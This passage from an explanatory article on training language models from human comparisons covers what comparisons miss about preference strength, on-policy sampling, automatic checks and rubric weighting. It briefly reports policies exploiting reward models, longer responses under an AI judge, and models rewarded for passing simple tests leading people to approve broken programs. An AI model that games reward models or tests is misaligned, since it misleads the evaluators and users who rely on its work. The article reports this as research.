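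Both studies had very few options, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after some exposure to the data. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when the groups carry no information about people's preferences, no method, including this one, can improve on the worst-case guarantee for a single policy. Within each group, comparisons still don't record how strongly people feel.

### Fresh comparisons and checkable results

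Developers who collect comparisons during training can concentrate on responses that the current policy is likely to give. Brodkey and colleagues pair a response from the current policy with a random alternative in one version of their method. For a given accuracy, their bound on the number of comparisons then grows in proportion to m − 1, where m is the number of options, instead of m(m − 1)/2 for random pairs. With 100 options, the bound is 50 times lower, and the difference increases as a model gains options.

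Fresh comparisons can also correct a reward model where the policy has started to exploit it, but they don't recover information about the strength of preferences. Zhao and colleagues' theorem holds even when the developer can request unlimited comparisons of any strategies at any point in training.

Some of the benefit may come from fresh responses, even without new human labels. Wang and colleagues started from a model that scored 55.7 on Arena-Hard. Versions trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses scored slightly lower. Two methods that trained on the policy's own new responses, rated by a fixed reward model, reached 58.6 and 85.0. The gap between those two scores shows that the training algorithm also matters a great deal. An AI judge graded the benchmark responses, and the best policy's responses were 27% longer than the original model's.

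Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is, but automatic checks avoid this problem when success is clear-cut. In the earlier backtracking example, backtracking solved 90 of 100 problems and the direct strategy solved 60, so counting correct answers favours backtracking, even though comparisons favoured the direct strategy by 60 to 30. Zhao and colleagues note that even noisy observations of the true utilities would be enough to find the best policy, given unlimited data and training.

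A check can still measure the wrong thing. In the programming experiment described earlier, rewarding models for passing two simple tests made people more likely to approve broken programs. Checks alone also don't measure how much a success matters, since a solved puzzle and a corrected drug dose may each count as one success.

Rubrics extend scoring to work such as research reports and trip planning, but someone has to decide how many points each criterion is worth. If a travel rubric gives one point for a friendly tone and one for wheelchair access, a friendly itinerary with an inaccessible hotel scores the same as an unfriendly one with an accessible hotel. Getting the weights right requires knowing how strong people's preferences are, which is the information that comparisons leave out.
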